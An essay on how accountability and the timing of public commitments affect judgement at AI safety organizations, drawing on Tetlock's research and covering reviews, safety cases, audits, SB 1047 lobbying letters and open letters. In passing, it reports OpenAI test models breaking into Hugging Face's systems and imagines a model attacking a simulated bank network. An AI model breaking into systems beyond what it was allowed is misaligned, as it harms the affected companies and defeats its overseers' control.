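This suggests that more complex thinking is not always better. Attention to detail helped people predict answers in the 1987 personality test but hurt them here. Someone who expects questions may look for a way each fact could be relevant, because she can imagine a listener asking why she ignored it. People also normally assume that nobody gives them information without a reason, and participants who expect the experimenter to question them may take that assumption more seriously. Even if that explains part of the effect, the same error can happen at work, where staff may assume that a colleague had a reason for including each paragraph of a briefing.

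Suppose a team finds that an AI model broke into a simulated bank network in nine out of ten attempts. Its draft report also notes that the model writes politely, comes from a company with a good reputation and plays chess badly. None of these facts weakens the evidence that the model can break into such a network. But a team that expects hard questions might soften its conclusion because of them, and the report would then look more balanced and score higher for complexity. Accountability before a decision seems to help most when someone has first worked out which evidence is relevant.

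### Signs from working life

Tetlock looked for changes in complexity outside the laboratory in a 1981 study of American presidents' policy statements. The statements became much more complex soon after a president took office, didn't keep growing more complex as he gained experience, and became simpler again when he ran for re-election. Tetlock concluded that candidates simplify their message to win votes, since gradual learning in office would have produced a slower, lasting rise.

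Presidents' speeches became more complex after campaigns full of promises, which suggests that commitment does not always narrow people's thinking. But we cannot tell from speeches what a president or his speechwriters thought in private, because speeches, unlike the confidential lists of 1989, are meant to win over an audience. Campaign groups and institutes have similar reasons to simplify, so a one-sided or nuanced press release may not reflect how thoroughly the organization is still debating the question internally.

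People also conform to a known audience at work. Sluga gives the example of a manager who rates an employee's performance and must then face that employee, who wants a high rating. Ratings often rise as a result. Some companies have committees of other managers review the ratings, so that each manager must also answer to people with different preferences. An institute that reviews its funder's work, or a testing company that reports on a client's model, faces similar pressure to reach a favourable result.

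### From one listener to an organization

None of this research involved an AI safety organization. Some of the differences between a student with one listener and an institute with staff, funders and a public record could make the effect stronger in the institute, and others could make it weaker.

A participant in the 1989 study who changed their mind would have been briefly embarrassed, whereas an organization that does so may lose donors, staff or allies in the legislature. Sluga cites a business simulation by Frederick Fox and Staw which suggests that people were most committed to a failing course when they answered to a sceptical audience and had little job security. A small policy group with one-year grants and hostile critics is in a similar position, so I expect it to defend itself more stubbornly than the students did.

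Errors can also do more harm in organizations. A student who misjudges tuition fees harms nobody, but a testing organization that wrongly declares a model safe may contribute to an accident. This gives its staff a stronger reason to look for mistakes while they can still correct them quietly. High stakes probably increase both the benefit of scrutiny before an announcement and the pressure to bolster the announced position afterward.

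The public record adds to that pressure. Participants in the 1989 study gave their ratings to one stranger, but anyone can find an institute's old reports and compare them with the new ones. Critics may present a revision as proof of carelessness, while admirers may treat it as proof of honesty. An organization that expects mostly the second reaction has less reason to be defensive about its record. This fits Tetlock's model, in which people defend a stand to keep their audience's respect, because some audiences respect a correction.

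The members of an organization are also not equally attached to its views. Staw's result suggests that a new director who inherits a position on open-source models would find it easier to abandon than the predecessor who chose it. Junior researchers may never have agreed with it. These people can raise objections that the person who announced the position would overlook. But organizations recruit people who like their positions, and those who disagree may leave, so an institute's staff might all sincerely share its view without feeling any pressure to defend it. Sluga's dissertation covers only individuals, but he notes that accountability sometimes works better for teams, so we can't assume that a group has its members' faults to a greater degree.

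Organizations usually answer to several audiences at once. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, argue that the main difficulty is conflict between the audiences' demands, rather than the number of audiences. They expect people to cope either by working harder on the problem or by taking an easy way out. An institute whose funder wants a pause and whose government contacts want faster progress cannot please both by adopting either view. This might make its staff think more carefully, as people do when they don't know their audience's views, or it might equally lead them to publish something so vague that neither side objects.

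Some evidence about this comes from public agencies. According to Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability*, chief executives of agencies find conflicting demands a major challenge. Where demands conflict, overseers exert more control, agencies cultivate supporters, and both sides have more contact and process more information. Processing more information resembles the careful preparation of Tetlock's participants, but cultivating supporters has no equivalent in his experiments, because a student could not replace a conservative partner with a friendlier one.

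Organizations can also change what their audience believes. Tetlock told Beck that voters are supposed to hold leaders to account, but that leaders have far more money and expertise to influence voters' views. AI laboratories have a similar advantage over the public, since they know much more about their own models and decide how much to publish about them. An organization that can persuade its judges has less need to examine itself. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much public scrutiny leads a laboratory to criticize itself, and they may be a better guide to a small institute that answers to specialists it cannot influence.

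Much of what organizations call accountability does not require anyone to explain anything. A funder may renew a grant because a report attracted many readers, or a board may judge a campaign by whether a bill passed. Sluga distinguishes a narrow sense of accountability, which includes giving an account of oneself, from a broad sense in which others only evaluate and reward or punish. Tetlock's explanation for preemptive self-criticism depends on the narrow sense, because people anticipate objections they expect to have to answer. Targets and performance reviews are therefore unlikely to prompt as much self-criticism as a conversation with an informed sceptic.

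Schillemans observes that regulators need independence to do their work, and that people often take independence to mean the absence of accountability. He suggests that regulators explain individual judgements to professional peers or respected outsiders who cannot give them orders. An organization that tests AI models could do the same without submitting to the companies that make them. His results with the legal professionals offer some support for this, because they were preparing to face such an audience, although they risked only embarrassment.

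Finally, organizations seldom consider a question without having taken a position on related ones. A group's campaign for a pause in AI development affects its later views on testing, export controls and open models. Even if the group consults widely before publishing a paper on export controls, its staff may look for the conclusion that fits the pause. An established organization is usually somewhere between the committed and uncommitted participants in the 1989 study. Its best opportunity to examine a subject with an open mind comes before its first statement on it, and each later statement probably makes open-minded scrutiny a little harder.

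Only research inside organizations can show the net effect of these differences. In their chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers told intelligence agencies that accountability was "no panacea" and called for carefully controlled trials in phases, to check that the desired effects outweighed the undesired ones. AI safety organizations could run such a trial on their own reports, tossing a coin for each one to decide whether outside critics question the authors before or after the director announces the conclusion. Readers who don't know the result of the toss could then judge how much the authors changed their conclusions in response to sound objections.

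The main obstacle would be sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 63 reports in each group, or 126 in all. An institute that publishes twenty reports a year would need more than six years to produce that many, so several organizations would have to pool their results.

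## Arranging scrutiny before the decision is made

Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants an accurate answer, cares more about how people reached their answer than what it was, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003), they warn that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the details.

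Suppose a small policy institute must decide whether to support a law under which companies would need a licence to train the largest AI models. It could turn these conditions into a procedure:

1. The project lead writes a page that separates what the institute has already settled from what is still open. It may have backed regulation in general for years without ever having compared licences with, say, stricter liability for damage.
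2. The lead chooses who will question the drafters, and fixes a date.
3. Before the drafters read any evidence, the lead tells them that they will have to explain their reasoning on that date.
4. The director and the questioners keep their own preferences to themselves until the session is over.
5. The director decides, writes down the reasons, and only then tells donors, partners or journalists.

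Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, but it adds only a page of writing and an afternoon of questions to a paper that takes three months.

The page in step 1 also keeps the director from presenting a settled question as open. If she has already promised a donor that the institute will support licences, debating that would waste the reviewers' time. She can still ask them to check the cost estimates or the definition of a large model, if those are open.

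### Telling the drafters before they start

The institute's drafters should hear about the session before they start reading, since being told late did not help the participants in Tetlock and Kim's personality test. They also need to notice the message, and Schillemans's regulators mostly did not notice theirs. An hour in the calendar when drafters must answer questions in person is harder to miss than a line in a project plan.

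Most people who work on AI safety already have opinions on the questions they study. Many took their jobs because of those opinions, and some have defended them online for years. A researcher who wrote a popular essay in favour of licences, for example, has committed herself before the project begins. The project lead could give the draft to a colleague who has said nothing on the subject and have him interview the researcher as a source. An institute with six employees may have no such colleague, but it can look for narrower questions on which she has taken no public position, such as which agency should issue the licences or when it should revoke one.

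If a government gives the public six weeks to comment on a proposal, an institute may not have time for a draft, a review and a rewrite. It could instead hold the review session in the first week, on a two-page outline of the considerations on each side. The drafters would have put little work into the outline, so they would probably find it easier to abandon than a finished paper.

### Audiences with known opinions

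In a small field, it is hard to find an audience whose views are unknown. A drafter at an AI safety institute usually knows what its main funder thinks about licences. She has read the likely reviewers' posts and can guess what the industry's lobbyists will say. Participants in the 1989 experiment moved their opinions towards a partner whose politics they knew, and experienced professionals can do something similar. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real account, research and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A drafter can lead with the findings her funder will like without writing anything false, so a fact-checker would not catch the problem.

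The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy for foreign policy decisions, in which advisers argue for competing options in front of a leader. Tetlock discussed it in his 1985 chapter. According to Psych Safety, the advisers don't know the top leaders' views, so they can't simply agree with them. A director can copy this by asking equally hard questions about each option. She needs to phrase them carefully, because "why couldn't we support licences?" would reveal her leaning to the drafters. A director who has campaigned for licences for ten years cannot hide her leaning, and would do better to let someone else run the session.

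The institute could make reviewers less predictable by listing six qualified people who disagree with one another and choosing two at random once the drafters have finished preparing. The drafters would know all six names but not which two they would face, so they could not safely copy anyone's view. Tetlock's participants, by contrast, expected to face a stranger. Drafters might still take a position in the middle of the six people's views, and a reviewer should ask them why that position is right.

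Funders are harder to deal with because they can end the project. A funder could agree not to comment on drafts and promise in the grant agreement that renewal will not depend on the conclusion, but the drafters may still try to guess what would please it. The institute can at least make sure that they spend their time preparing to answer questions from someone else. A drafter will probably think more about a meeting with a sceptical engineer next week than about a grant renewal next year, although no experiment has compared the two.

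Reviewers from opposite camps may not be a good substitute for reviewers whose views are unknown. In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000), Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock studied people who had to answer to audiences that disagreed. The conflict led some people to work hard at finding a complex compromise, but it also led to evasion, in which people tried to avoid the difficulty instead of thinking it through. An institute could evade the question of licences by calling for more research, setting up a working group or postponing the paper until after an election.

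To keep the drafters from stalling, it seems better to ask them for the best case for each option and tell them that the director will choose one on a fixed date. They would then have no position of their own to defend. Making them declare a recommendation before they meet the reviewers could also prevent stalling, but it would commit them to a view just before the questioning, which the procedure is meant to avoid.

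Tetlock told Beck that people who answer to too many audiences can fall into "analysis paralysis", so two or three well-chosen reviewers are probably more useful than a dozen.

### Informed reviewers with a legitimate reason to ask

Drafters have to believe that their reviewers want the right answer. Many people with strong opinions about AI licences have a stake in the result. A company may fear the cost, and a campaigner may have promised her supporters a victory. Either may be right, but a drafter who expects a reviewer to object whatever the evidence shows has little reason to look for weaknesses in her own argument. An institute can look for reviewers who have publicly changed their minds or praised careful work that contradicted their views.

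Reviewers also need to know enough to find the weak points. A reviewer who cannot tell a good capability test from a poor one will mostly respond to confident writing, and drafters will learn to write that way. But the people who know most about testing AI models often work at the laboratories or at allied institutes, and many of them know one another.

Tetlock and Mellers describe the same tension in intelligence work. If analysts depend completely on politicians' approval, they may become afraid to report anything unwelcome. If they answer only to each other, they might start to write only for each other, like academics. Tetlock and Mellers compare possible arrangements with the US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy with substantial independence, and with political appointees, whom the president can dismiss at any time. They do not say where intelligence agencies should fall between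 the two, because that depends on whether one worries more about pushy politicians or about analysts who pursue their own agenda.

For the paper on licences, the institute might invite an engineer who has run large training jobs and a lawyer who has worked on medicine licensing. The lawyer would know how licensing fails in practice and would have no reputation to protect in arguments about AI. The drafters couldn't guess her opinion of AI licences, since she may not have one yet. People from neighbouring fields can therefore meet several of the conditions at once, if someone explains the technical background to them.

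Legitimacy depends on how the drafters see the person asking. In a passage that Beck quotes, Lerner and Tetlock wrote that people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task. If a commentator has called the institute a front for the AI industry, its staff are likely to react in one of these ways to his objections, even the correct ones. The lead could ask a trusted colleague to put his best argument in her own words, so that the drafters' dislike of him doesn't keep them from answering it.

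Small changes of wording may also affect whether people feel respected. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) contrasts "we ask that you explain how you reached your conclusions" with "you will be required to explain". It also contrasts telling people to defend their views with asking them to help the listener understand why they see things as they do. The first change can turn a polite request into a demand, and the second can turn an interrogation into an expression of curiosity. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not fully investigated how such changes affect decisions, but asking politely takes no extra effort.

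### Judging the method or the result

The condition that an audience should care about method is based partly on a 1996 paper by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates. They compared people who had to account for how they made probability judgements with people who had to account for how accurate the judgements were. Patil and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that process accountability produces better-calibrated probabilities.

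Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations. One is that people accountable for outcomes may become so stressed that they think rigidly, while people accountable for their process feel socially safe as long as they use a defensible procedure. The other is that process accountability directs people's attention to how to make a good judgement, while outcome accountability gives them only the goal of being right.

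Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who answered for their method considered more of the relevant information but also more of the irrelevant information (reported in Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen, 2017). This tendency underlies the dilution effect. A reviewer at the institute should therefore ask "why is this in the paper?" as well as "what have you left out?"

Patil and colleagues, one of whom is Tetlock, doubt that the laboratory comparisons apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know which methods the evaluator considered good, so they protected themselves by choosing the most defensible approach they could find. This made their thinking more even-handed. Employees usually know the approved method and can follow it to look rational even if it is defective, just as people adopt the opinions of a listener whose views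 they know.

In studies including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, people under process accountability expected an interview about their reasoning, while those under outcome accountability received only a bonus for good results and met nobody. Patil and colleagues think the interview may have signalled respect. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability might come from that signal or from expecting a conversation, and an organization that replaces the conversation with a form could lose that part of the advantage.

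This suggests that the institute should publish its standards but not its questions. Tetlock and Mellers list the standards that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2007. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and either stay consistent over time or explain why they changed. These would all suit a paper on AI licences. But if the drafters know the exact questions in advance, they will prepare only for those. If the reviewer can ask anything within the standards, the drafters have a reason to examine the whole argument.

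A careful process can still fail. Tetlock and Mellers point out that peer reviewers can miss errors because they think alike, or because a dogmatic superior has intimidated them. They favour experiments with hybrid systems, which judge both process and results. Their example is banks that reward traders for profit but limit the risks they may take to earn it. A trader can lose his job for making too much money in a forbidden way. An AI safety organization could similarly judge a report by its method when it comes out and by its accuracy once the results are known.

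According to Tetlock and Mellers, people who distrust an organization tend to demand evidence of results, because they expect it to fake a rigorous process. An institute's internal review may therefore do little to persuade its opponents, however much it improves the paper. If an employer judges some staff by their methods and others by their results, the second group may conclude that the employer does not trust them.

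Stricter accountability of either kind may only change which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with equally skilled analysts who must say whether a country is building nuclear weapons. An analyst who fears missing a weapons programme will raise many false alarms, and one who fears false alarms will miss real programmes. Pressure can move an analyst from one kind of mistake to the other without making her any better at telling which countries are building weapons.

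The same applies to a team that tests AI models. Suppose that scores for dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, and that dangerous models score one standard deviation higher on average. If the team raises an alarm at any score above the midpoint between the averages, it will catch 69 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 31 percent of the harmless ones. If critics then attack the team for missing a dangerous model, and it lowers the cut-off by one standard deviation, it will catch 93 percent of the dangerous models but also flag 69 percent of the harmless ones. The team will look more vigilant, and the critics may think they have improved its work, but the test will be no better at distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones.

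Reviewers can improve the test itself only if they question how it works, for instance by asking whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Choosing a cut-off means judging which error is worse, and the team's director should choose it before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise the team may choose the cut-off that gives the answer it expected.

### Early leanings

People may not read evidence neutrally even when nobody has taken a stand. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, psychologists at Cornell University's business school, showed this with mock jurors in 2001. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that 126 students received background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case, while another 122 received similar material. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports that, across two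 studies, both students and prospective jurors tilted new evidence towards whichever side they already favoured.

Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. Suppose a juror slightly favours the plaintiff after the opening arguments. She reads an ambiguous affidavit as helping the plaintiff, which strengthens her leaning and affects how she reads the next one. By the end she may be confident of a verdict she would have rejected if she had read the same documents in a different order. She has told no one her view, so a wish to appear consistent in public cannot explain the distortion.

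A team that keeps its conclusion open for three months may therefore end with a firm view that was heavily influenced by the first week. A researcher who begins with two studies of successful licensing may read a mixed third study as another success. The experiment is an imperfect guide because a juror must choose between two sides, while the author of a policy paper can recommend something in between. But many decisions at AI safety organizations also have only two options, such as whether to sign a letter or whether to call a model safe.

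Leanings can also come from outside the evidence. In *Understanding pretrial publicity*, Hope, Memon and McGeorge describe prejudicial news coverage before a trial as a serious source of bias. They looked for predecisional distortion in 116 students who acted as jurors, some of whom had seen such coverage. At an institute, the equivalent might be a news story about a frightening new model, or a remark by the director in the office chat on the day the project starts.

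Telling people early that they will be questioned may help. In Tetlock's murder trial experiment, the order of the evidence did not sway participants who expected to justify their verdicts. But he did not measure how they interpreted each piece of evidence, so the same warning might not remove the distortion that Carlson and Russo found.

The institute could also have its staff read the evidence in different orders. If there are twelve studies of licensing in other industries, four people could each read all twelve and rate how strongly each one supports licences. If a study looks favourable only to those who read it after several studies in which licensing succeeded, the earlier studies may have distorted their judgement, and the lead can ask someone who hasn't read the others to read that study alone. It would also help if the staff wrote down beforehand what kind of result would count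 against licences, since people are less able to reinterpret a result after they have said what it would mean.

Reviewers have leanings too. A reviewer who reads the introduction first learns which conclusion the drafters favour, and this may affect how she judges the evidence. She could instead read the evidence and the list of options first, form her own view, and then read the draft.

### Embedded evaluators, safety cases and audits

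Several arrangements for scrutinizing AI companies appeared in 2026, and they apply at different points in a company's decisions. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having evaluators from other organizations work inside their companies. That month OpenAI also began to require a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go on. Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits.

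Embedded evaluators can act earliest. Because they work alongside the staff, they can ask why a test is missing while the plan is still a draft and no one senior has defended it. Evaluators who see only finished results lose this advantage. Even if they work in the same building, they are in the same position as a critic commenting on a published paper.

The evaluators' influence may also fade. After a few months, the staff will know what each evaluator worries about, and can prepare for those worries and neglect others. An evaluator who accepted a set of safeguards in March will also find it awkward to call them inadequate in June. Rotating the evaluators would reduce both problems, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. Even with full access, evaluators can't change a decision if management can ignore them without anyone outside finding out.

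A safety case also comes before a decision, because the company cannot continue training until someone has made the argument. It states its premises explicitly, so a reader can challenge them one at a time. But the question of whether to continue may not be open in the sense Tetlock's model requires, because the company usually wants to continue and the people writing the safety case know it. Their task is to argue for a stated conclusion, which is close to what defensive people do without being asked.

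The company could improve a safety case by having a separate group write the strongest case against continuing, and by stating in advance which test results would refute the safety case. The decision-maker should read both documents before saying which way she leans. Even so, a safety case is more useful for stopping a weakly supported plan than for finding a plan nobody had considered.

Annual audits mostly examine decisions that have already been made. An auditor who questions a release eight months later is talking to people who have defended it ever since, and the auditor cannot withdraw the model. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also knows which finding the company would like.

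An annual audit can still affect later decisions, because staff know when they make them that an auditor will come. Whether this makes them more self-critical probably depends on what the auditor asks. A manager who has to explain why he rejected an objection has a reason to think more carefully about the next one, but if the auditor only checks that a risk assessment exists, his incentive is to complete the file.

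An auditor can also check the order of events by comparing the dates on which staff heard about a review, received the reviewers' objections, reached a decision and told outsiders. If the press release is older than the objections, the review could not have informed the announcement. These dates are more reliable than interviews, in which staff may sincerely misjudge how open-minded they were.

These arrangements apply to AI companies and do not cover an independent institute's paper on licences or a campaign group's forecast, so such organizations have to arrange their own scrutiny. Two institutes with different funders could lend each other a researcher for a month, with access to drafts and permission to publish a dissent. This would give each institute an embedded critic for little more than the cost of travel.

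## Deciding when to announce a policy position

The institute's director has now heard the reviewers, decided to support licences for training the largest AI models and written down her reasons. She could announce the position this week or wait six months, by which time another country will have published the first results of its own licensing scheme.

If she announces now, changing her mind will mean a public retraction and some awkward calls to allies, rather than the afternoon of editing it would take if she waited. Tetlock's experiments suggest that she may also be less likely to notice that she needs to change it. But if she waits the six months, legislators may settle the text of a bill without hearing from the institute, other groups won't know whether it will support them, and outsiders can't point out mistakes in a position they haven't seen.

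### What an early announcement can achieve

An early statement can reach legislators while they are still working on a law. In June 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", asking AI companies to let staff criticize them about risks. California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of models costing at least $100 million to train to write safety plans. An Assembly committee analysis quoted the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the weak obligations the employees had complained about. The analysis doesn't show whether the letter changed any votes.

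Six of the 13 signed anonymously. In the 1989 experiment, people who stated an opinion anonymously did not think less complexly afterwards, so these six may have found it easier to keep an open mind than the seven who gave their names. But an anonymous signature probably persuades fewer people.

Announcing also tells potential allies where an organization stands. If ten institutes privately favour licences but each waits for another to say so first, none will speak. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone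 knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, which is hard to achieve through private conversations.

Politicians also want others to support their positions publicly. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their campaign group, PauseAI, but asked for more public support. A commenter on the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that public letters give policymakers cover to act. Another thought that employees' letters work only on the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive. Both commenters were offering impressions, and I know of no study that settles the question.

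Coordination has a drawback that Tetlock's model helps explain. Each ally who endorses a position gains a stake in it, which leaves one fewer impartial person to examine it. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. If the statement has a flaw, some of the people best able to find it now have a reason to defend it.

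Finally, publication draws criticism. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a reader passed on an argument that skilled political operators could take over the public support that PauseAI gathers. AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, win an exemption for "safety research" and use the rules to suppress competitors. He cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent, which was supposed to restrain American railways but may have ended up helping them limit competition.

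A volunteer from PauseAI's Australian branch replied that the group had already heard a version of this objection in private. When he proposed guidelines for ethical investment to a meeting of national branches, someone with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes about sham industry bodies. So a varied group of colleagues can find some of the objections that outsiders would raise. Another commenter complained that the authors had played down PauseAI's links with PauseAI US, a separate organization whose director, he said, had unfairly attacked him and others. Colleagues are less likely to raise a complaint like that. Publication is most useful for finding objections that insiders are too polite, too loyal or too alike to make.

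### A simple model of the cost

The director can estimate what announcing early would cost her with five numbers:

- p is the chance that later evidence will show the position to be wrong.
- q is the chance that the institute would then correct it, if it had not announced it.
- d is the amount by which announcing lowers that chance.
- L is the loss from keeping a wrong position.
- R is the cost of reversing a position in public.

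If the position is right, the model counts no cost either way. If it is wrong and the institute has kept it private, the institute fails to correct it with probability 1 − q and loses L. If it is wrong and public, the chance of failure rises to 1 − q + d, and a successful correction, which has probability q − d, costs R. Subtracting the private case from the public one leaves dL + (q − d)R. Since this matters only when the position is wrong, the expected cost of announcing now is:

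p × [dL + (q − d)R]

If p = 0.3, q = 0.8, d = 0.2, L = 100 and R = 10, the expected loss from announcing is 0.3 × (20 + 6), or 7.8. Of 100 such positions, 30 turn out to be wrong. If the institute keeps the positions private, it corrects 24 of the 30 and leaves six uncorrected. If it announces them, it corrects 18 and leaves 12. The six extra mistakes add 600 and the 18 public reversals add 180, for a total of 780, or 7.8 per position.

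If the director is more confident and sets p at 0.05, the expected loss falls to 1.3. If she puts the benefit of speaking now instead of in six months at 4 on the same scale, she should announce the position with a 5 percent chance of being wrong and hold back the one with a 30 percent chance. The expected loss equals the benefit when the chance of being wrong is 4/26, or about 15 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on d. With p at 0.3 and the other inputs unchanged, the cost is 2.4 if d is zero and 13.2 if d is 0.4. No study has measured d for organizations, and the 1989 experiment did not measure it even for individuals.

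Even the sign of d is uncertain, because announcing makes the institute more defensive but also brings in critics. If critics raise the chance of correction from 0.8 to 0.9, d is −0.1 and announcing changes the expected loss by −0.3, so it would be slightly better than silence even before counting its other benefits. With these values of q, L and R, critics would have to raise the chance of correction by about nine percentage points to offset the embarrassment of public reversals. An institute that has already questioned its drafters in private has less to gain from critics, since it will have found some of the mistakes.

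The model leaves out the harm that a wrong position does before anyone corrects it. If the legislature votes on licences next month and the institute persuades it to pass a bad law, a correction in the autumn will come too late to affect the vote. For a position tied to a single vote, the director should subtract that possible harm from the benefit of speaking.

She is also a poor judge of p, since the more convinced she is, the lower her estimate will be. She could ask the reviewers to write down their own estimates before she tells them hers.

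### Support with named amendments

An organization can lower both d and R by saying in advance what would change its position. Anthropic (2024) did this in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee. It refused to support SB 1047 as written and listed the amendments it wanted. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of them, and said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some.

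The committee then amended the bill. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom an assessment signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He placed the new text about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and thought the amended bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with what Amodei reported.

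| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill, as Amodei described it in August |
|---|---|
| Before any harm occurs, let the state act only on missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Much narrower powers, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding liability | Included |
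| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Remove the duty on cloud providers to check the identity of large customers | Not addressed |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not addressed |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Notice period still too short |

Fortune (2024) also reported that the amendments removed the new regulator. Anyone, including legislators, journalists and Anthropic's competitors, could compare the list with the bill to see whether the company kept its word. Anthropic went from opposing the bill to cautiously favouring it in 29 days, and it did not have to retract anything because it had said in July what would change its position.

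Readers of the July letter could not have predicted whether the company would support or oppose the bill if the legislature accepted only some of the amendments. When that happened, Amodei set out the arguments for and against the bill without asking Newsom to sign it. An institute that wants to be more predictable could say which of its amendments are essential.

Anthropic's conditions were also almost entirely about the text of the bill. It did not name a test result or an accident that would make it want a stronger law. Amodei came closest when he wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once the industry had established best practices. The company was also bargaining over a law it would have to obey, and some of its amendments would have lightened its own duties. A list of conditions shows what would change an organization's public position, but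 the organization may have written it with a closed mind.

Other participants left themselves less room to revise their positions. On 7 August, before the committee amended the bill, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) strongly supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Taken literally, that phrase commits them to opposing any amendment that weakens the bill. Among the bill's critics, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments on 19 August but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", an objection that is hard to resolve by changing individual clauses.

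Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a new California bill regulating developers of powerful AI systems, and said it had first considered the lessons of SB 1047. Because it had already published its specific objections to the earlier bill, it could support the new one without seeming to contradict itself.

### A fixed text for many people to sign

An open letter is hard to revise because every signer would have to approve the change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that over 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence. A writer who came to regret one clause of such a letter could publish a new one, but the signatures would remain on the original.

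*Pacing the Frontier* dealt with this by asking for very little. It asked the government to help develop the means for a slowdown, in case the world needs one, but did not call for a slowdown itself. As thezvi points out, people could therefore sign whether or not they thought the time for a slowdown had come. He could have endorsed the statement both before and after changing his own mind. He had thought a forced slowdown premature until OpenAI's test models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, after which he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt some of its work.

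Evidence could still count against the statement if, for example, researchers found that nobody can verify whether a rival country is slowing down, or that governments would use the new tools to protect established companies from competition. But almost nothing that happens to AI models would refute it. So p in the model is low, perhaps nearer 0.05 than 0.3, and signing early has little downside.

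A vague statement is easier to sign, but a signature on it reveals less about the signer's views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the disagreements among the signers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. If the government proposed a treaty, it could not tell from the list of names how many signers would support it. The comments some signers added to the website are more informative than their signatures, and each of these signers has a statement of her own that she can later revise.

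Some employees may also have known what their employers wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the letter appeared. Signing a text your employer approves of takes less independence than signing the 2024 letter, in which employees complained about their employers' confidentiality agreements.

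Outsiders notice when a prominent person or organization doesn't sign a public letter. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic was missing from another July 2026 letter, which defended AI models that anyone can download, and that the company published its own position three days later. An ordinary employee can decline to sign without comment. By a count that thezvi reproduces, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it came out. A chief executive or the director of a well-known institute has less freedom, because people treat her absence as a position, and she may have to state one before she is ready.

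It is hard to tell what the letter achieved, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier, and the breach would have changed the debate anyway. In late September President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary safety pact, which KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* describes as a 308-word agreement with few details. The pact relies on companies monitoring themselves, whereas the letter's signers had asked for an international effort led by governments.

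### A demand that defines the group

PauseAI is named after its policy. Its October proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called on developers to stop training any system that surpasses GPT-4 until people know how to make such systems safe and can govern them democratically. Under the proposal, an international agency would approve large training runs, and the world would never train systems beyond GPT-4 if nobody could make them safe.

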